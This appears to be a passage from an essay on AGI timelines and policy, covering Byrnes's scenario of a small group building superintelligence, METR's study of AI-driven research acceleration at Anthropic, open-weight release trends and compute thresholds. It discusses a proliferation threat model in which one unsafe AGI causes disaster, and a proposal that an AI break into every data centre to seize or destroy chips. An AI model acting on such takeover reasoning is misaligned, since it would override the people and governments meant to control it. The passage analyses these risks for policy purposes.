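In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the best case for a surprise of this kind. He expects a small group working on a new kind of AI to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at working things out) with almost no warning.

Byrnes thinks language models will never reach AGI, because most of their ability comes from imitating human text. The human brain shows that there is another way to achieve general intelligence. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and Byrnes believes it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. A genome of about 25,000 genes has to specify that algorithm along with the rest of the body, so it can't be very complicated. Yet people with the same brain design have invented farming, computers and space rockets. Byrnes concludes that there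 is a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm that no one has found yet.

AGI may also need little hardware. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system, with a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that would be about 2 × 10²², which eight H100s could supply in about ten weeks. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to use eight H100s for that long.

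Byrnes expects the final stage to be short, allowing at most two years and 30 person-years of research for it. A system that learns from experience has to reach human understanding without copying it, as AlphaZero did in chess. Most of the difficulty comes before the system does anything impressive, and going past human level then takes little extra work. The people most likely to start this stage are researchers who test small models and publish their papers and code, as much of the open community does.

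This is a minority view. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect a continuous path from language models to superintelligence.

One reply is that such a valuable algorithm would be hard to overlook for so long. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but points out that people could have come up with Bitcoin years earlier. Experiments on this scale also became cheap only recently, which helps Byrnes's case. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime. Renting that much compute now costs about $400,000 at $2 per H100-hour, and few people could have afforded to try it ten years ago.

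Critics also doubt that the brain is simple or that its algorithm would fit on a gaming card. The brain has around 100 trillion connections. If each needed one byte, storing them would take about 3,000 of the best gaming cards. Byrnes's much lower estimate depends on contested views about what the brain computes, and a connection may not correspond to a parameter.

Even if an algorithm could produce AGI with little compute, volunteers wouldn't necessarily find it. If thousands of groups could afford to train AGI, who built it first would depend on who had the idea and who recognized its importance. Companies produced most of the low-compute methods in Barnett's study. If an academic published a promising toy model, a large laboratory could test it at a thousand times the scale within days. An open group would probably stay ahead only if the early results looked unimpressive to everyone else,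 as Byrnes expects they would.

Language models may also discover the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes predicted in 2025 that they would remain research aids comparable to a programming library or a search engine. The evidence from Anthropic now makes that prediction look doubtful.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November by the evaluation group METR, is the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI speeds up research at a leading laboratory. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

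METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4.

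METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. But Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Tadepalli argues that the 80% figure is too high and puts AI's share below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute also speeds up progress. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. A company with money to spend can increase both, while volunteers who rent AI agents mostly get the labour.

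Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders who can't see it can't check the conclusion. But the redactions suggest that Anthropic believes it knows things its competitors don't.

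Secrecy of this kind could make a small group wait much longer. Suppose public methods reduce the compute needed threefold each year, while a laboratory's secret methods reduce it ninefold. The laboratory then gains an extra factor of three each year, which public methods take a year to make up, so each year of secrecy adds a year to the wait. In practice, ideas leak and other people rediscover them, so the effect would be smaller.

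### What could change the lag

Companies can also keep their best models to themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its internal models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) The data from public models alone would also fit a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says companies run their AI with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do.

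Even a company's own warnings may come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If a laboratory got close to AGI by automating its research, outsiders could not tell from its public models how close it was.

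The lag would also grow if open-weight companies stopped releasing their best models, and their policies change often. In April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Meta had reportedly discussed dropping an open Llama model in favour of a closed one, then said it would eventually release open versions of its next generation. Baidu did the opposite, opening its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success with R1. Epoch AI also thought that export controls and huge new American data centres could widen the compute gap between American and Chinese companies. It thought Chinese companies were unlikely to catch up much within two or three years.

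Other developments also help small groups. Each stronger open-weight release gives them a better starting point, and such releases have recently come within months of the best public closed models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that public models, which anyone can pay to use, are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development. Volunteers can now pay for capable AI research assistance that was not available two years ago.

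Governments may also keep open releases coming. Lambert expects wealthy countries without a leading AI company to build on open models because they have no other way to get started. Lambert also thinks a breakthrough that puts open models ahead is most likely to come from China, because companies there build on each other's published ideas. If that happened, an open-weight company with thousands of chips would probably benefit first, and volunteers would still be copying that company's work.

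The forces that lengthen open models' lag seem stronger just before AGI. A laboratory whose internal models speed up its research has a reason to keep them private, and it can run far more copies than volunteers can. But it also needs revenue, which requires selling good models that others can learn from. Open models may therefore stay a few months behind the best public models while falling further behind the best internal ones.

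### The proliferation argument

According to the proliferation argument, if AI keeps getting cheaper to develop, more and more groups will be able to build AGI, and eventually one will build it carelessly or for a harmful purpose. If a single unsafe AGI could cause an irreversible disaster, making most developers careful isn't enough. People who accept this argument conclude that whoever has safe AGI first must use it to stop anyone from building an unsafe one.

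The argument depends on the number of builders. If each has a 1% chance of making an unsafe AGI, and the chances are independent, ten builders have about a 10% chance of producing at least one. With 500 builders, the chance is over 99%.

The weaker assumption is that one unsafe system is enough. A careless group's AGI might be unable to overcome the AI that governments and companies have by then. This is less reassuring where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of someone using a somewhat weaker model to design toxic agents that even a very capable model may not easily find cures for.

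People also disagree about how much prevention is necessary. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Byrnes considers far more drastic measures, such as an AI that breaks into every data centre to secure or destroy the chips. An AI that capable could overpower everyone, so a mistake in its design might be as disastrous as the system it was supposed to prevent.

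If open communities only spread AGI after someone else builds it, the argument still applies, but there is time to act on it. The first AGI appears at a large developer that governments can identify, so they can test the system and strengthen defences before it spreads. But this only helps if the AGI is safe enough that the developer doesn't lose control of it.

In Byrnes's scenario, a small group could build the first AGI, and no safe AGI would exist to stop it. Safety methods would have to be ready and public beforehand, so that an unknown group could use them. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work on the safety of brain-like AI now, while it still looks irrelevant.

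### What this means for policy

If communities mainly spread AGI, the time before it becomes widely available depends heavily on a few companies' release decisions. Suppose a laboratory builds AGI in January and an open-weight company matches it in July. If the company publishes the weights, anyone who can rent a large enough server has AGI in July, and nobody can reverse the release. If it doesn't, a group with a thousandth of the laboratory's compute might need another four to six years to train its own. Theft would have the same effect as publication, so protecting the weights is as important as deciding whether to publish them.

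A government could require developers to test models before publishing the weights and to delay releasing any that have dangerous abilities. The length of the delay should depend on how long it takes to prepare defences. Fixing software might take months, but if a biological threat has no good defence, no delay may be long enough.

Limits on compute are also more useful if AGI starts in large training runs, but they have to tighten over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year (r = 3), a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to 4 × 10²³ after five years to cover the same capability. At r = 6, it would have to drop to 1.3 × 10²². The first figure is below the compute used for Covenant-72B. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that automated research could speed up these efficiency gains. A threshold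 would therefore last several years at most before it had to cover small companies and university departments.

Tadepalli sees a case for limiting research compute as well, since experiments drive much of progress. This could slow large laboratories considerably, but it would do little to prevent discoveries that require only a small amount of compute. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the methods that Barnett examined. The limit might even encourage laboratories to look for methods that need less compute, which small groups could later use.

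Under Byrnes's assumptions, neither tracking chips nor restricting research would do much. Groups of ten H100s are too common to track, and a government would have to restrict small experiments and academic papers. Byrnes considers such restrictions hopeless, pointing out that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, failed to stop it from spreading, and lost in court.

### Objections to restricting open work

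If large developers are likely to build the first AGI, restricting volunteers would do little to delay it and would mostly burden students and academics, who need models they can inspect and modify. Lambert also expects many businesses outside the wealthiest countries to depend on open models, because ChatGPT doesn't meet their needs. These are good reasons to limit any restrictions to the release of the strongest models' weights.

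Restrictions also concentrate power. Pilz and colleagues warn that leading companies may entrench their position even after their technical advantage shrinks. If only two or three companies had AGI, everyone else would depend on those companies' judgement and honesty. Open weights let independent researchers examine a model without the company's permission, whereas METR could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic.

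Restrictions would also be hard to enforce. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so American restrictions alone would mainly change whose models people download. Governments can't recall weights that are already public. Compute limits also miss some specialized systems. An early version of AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight H100s can supply in less than a day, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

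These objections are strongest against broad limits on who may train or study models. They are weaker against delaying the release of a model that has shown a dangerous ability in tests, because researchers could still study it under supervised access. But a delay would require the United States and China to cooperate and someone other than the developer to check the tests.
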